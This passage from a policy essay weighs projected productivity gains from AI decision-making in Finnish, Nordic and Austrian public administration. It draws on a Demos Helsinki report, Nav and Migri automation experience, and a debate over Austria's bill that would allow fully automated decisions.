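In June 2026, Juha Majanen, the most senior official at Finland's Ministry of Finance, described a public sector whose services, including health and social care, would run on AI by 2031. The ministry expects productivity to rise by at least 20 per cent, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026). EK's proposal to amend the constitution relies on similar hopes. Teemu Roos, a professor of computer science at the University of Helsinki, asked what the ministry based its calculation on. He said studies have typically found gains of a few per cent, and although most of them concern private companies, he saw no reason why the public sector should differ much.

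Consistency is a better argument for pleas like the one about hospital travel. Written rules treat everyone alike but cannot handle such pleas, while the officials who can handle them differ from one another. It is unknown how much officials differ on benefit pleas, but research on examiners gives an idea of how consistently people apply a shared standard. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams conducted by chatbots, reviews this research. In one study, 28 people graded computing work with the same marking guide and hardly agreed, and they were inconsistent even when regrading their own work. In a British clinical examination for doctors, examiners' strictness or leniency changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

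An applicant whose plea goes to the strictest official cannot know this or appeal on that ground. A single model would at least apply the same tendencies to everyone. An authority can also easily measure the model's inconsistency by asking it the same question a hundred times, and publish the result.

Officials make clear mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues gave the original questions from their final set to people working alone with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and 90.8 per cent of the answers were correct. The best models did better on a single try, even though the researchers had chosen the questions to make models fail. These people were not officials and the questions were not legal ones, but it is still unfair to compare AI with a flawless official.

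The drawback is that when one model decides every plea, any misunderstanding it has affects everyone in the same position. When 20 officials decide them, a misunderstanding by one official affects a twentieth of the applicants, and colleagues may notice it. Changing supplier may not help much, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions that Kelly and colleagues used, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems.

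### What the Nordic agencies found

The most direct evidence against expecting large savings comes from *AI, automation, and public authority*, a Demos Helsinki report that FEPS published in November 2026. The researchers assessed decision-making at 11 Nordic authorities, then studied three in depth through interviews and documents, one each in Finland, Norway and Sweden. They concluded that the main difficulties lie in organisations' abilities, legal interpretation, procurement, accountability and public trust, and rarely in the technology.

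Norway's welfare agency, Nav, has automated decisions on sickness benefit since 2018. Before that, one employee could handle more than 100 cases a day. Now software decides the easy cases, and an employee can handle fewer than ten a day because the remaining ones take much longer.

Staff have not become ten times less productive, since software now handles the rest of the cases. But automating most cases does not save most of the work. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases, 900 of them easy, and an employee can decide 100 easy cases or ten hard ones in a 7.5-hour day. An easy case then takes 4.5 minutes and a hard one 45, so the easy cases take 67.5 hours in total and the hard ones 75. If software handles all the easy cases, it saves 47 per cent of the time, minus the time spent on testing, monitoring and repairs. Finland's immigration service, Migri, which now automates decisions in eight types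 of residence permit, reports the same shift. According to Finér, its staff spend more time on complicated cases, quality assurance and testing.

If the hard cases take up most of the time, this could also be an argument for language models, because the remaining savings would come from software that can read a plea. Demos Helsinki answers that complex life situations are difficult to automate widely and that the authorities can use machine learning only to a limited extent, mainly as an aid. That describes the law and the technology the researchers encountered in their interviews, and models are improving fast. The argument about the authorities' own skills will hold up better. Johannes Mikkonen, who co-wrote the report, told Demokraatti that authorities need the skills to buy, steer and supervise complicated systems, and that without those skills public administration will come to depend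 on the companies that supply the systems.

The study has a point of view, since it belongs to a programme that social democratic think tanks run with trade unions. One of the unions is the Swedish one whose economist tried to find out how Trelleborg's welfare software worked. The study also covers only three agencies, which is too few to estimate savings across a whole public sector, but its findings make a gain of 20 per cent by 2031 look optimistic.

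### Austria's bill

Austria's government has proposed a looser law than Finland's. Its 2026 bill would amend the general administrative procedure act to allow decisions by AI. The Austrian Economic Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the bill and refers to "AI-supported" decisions in simple, standardised mass procedures. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works (2026) replied in September that the bill would also allow fully automated decisions, without requiring a human to make the final decision, and would not limit them to simple mass procedures.

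If that account is right, the bill resembles the 2018 Finnish proposals that parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected as too imprecise, and it would allow a language model to decide the plea about hospital travel. If the Chamber is right about how authorities intend to use the law, writing the limit into the text would not restrict what they plan to do.

Austrian applicants could still demand a human review under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the AI Act's duties for systems that decide on public benefits will apply from December 2027. But people have to ask for a review, and if they did so as rarely as they complain in the earlier calculation, most wrong refusals would stand.

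epicenter.works accepts that AI can make administration more efficient and wants the final responsibility to stay with a human. A compulsory human decision would help if officials had the time and the information to disagree with the model. If they had 90 seconds for each draft and had to justify every departure from it, an Austrian applicant would get a decision with an official's name on it and little more protection than the bill already offers.
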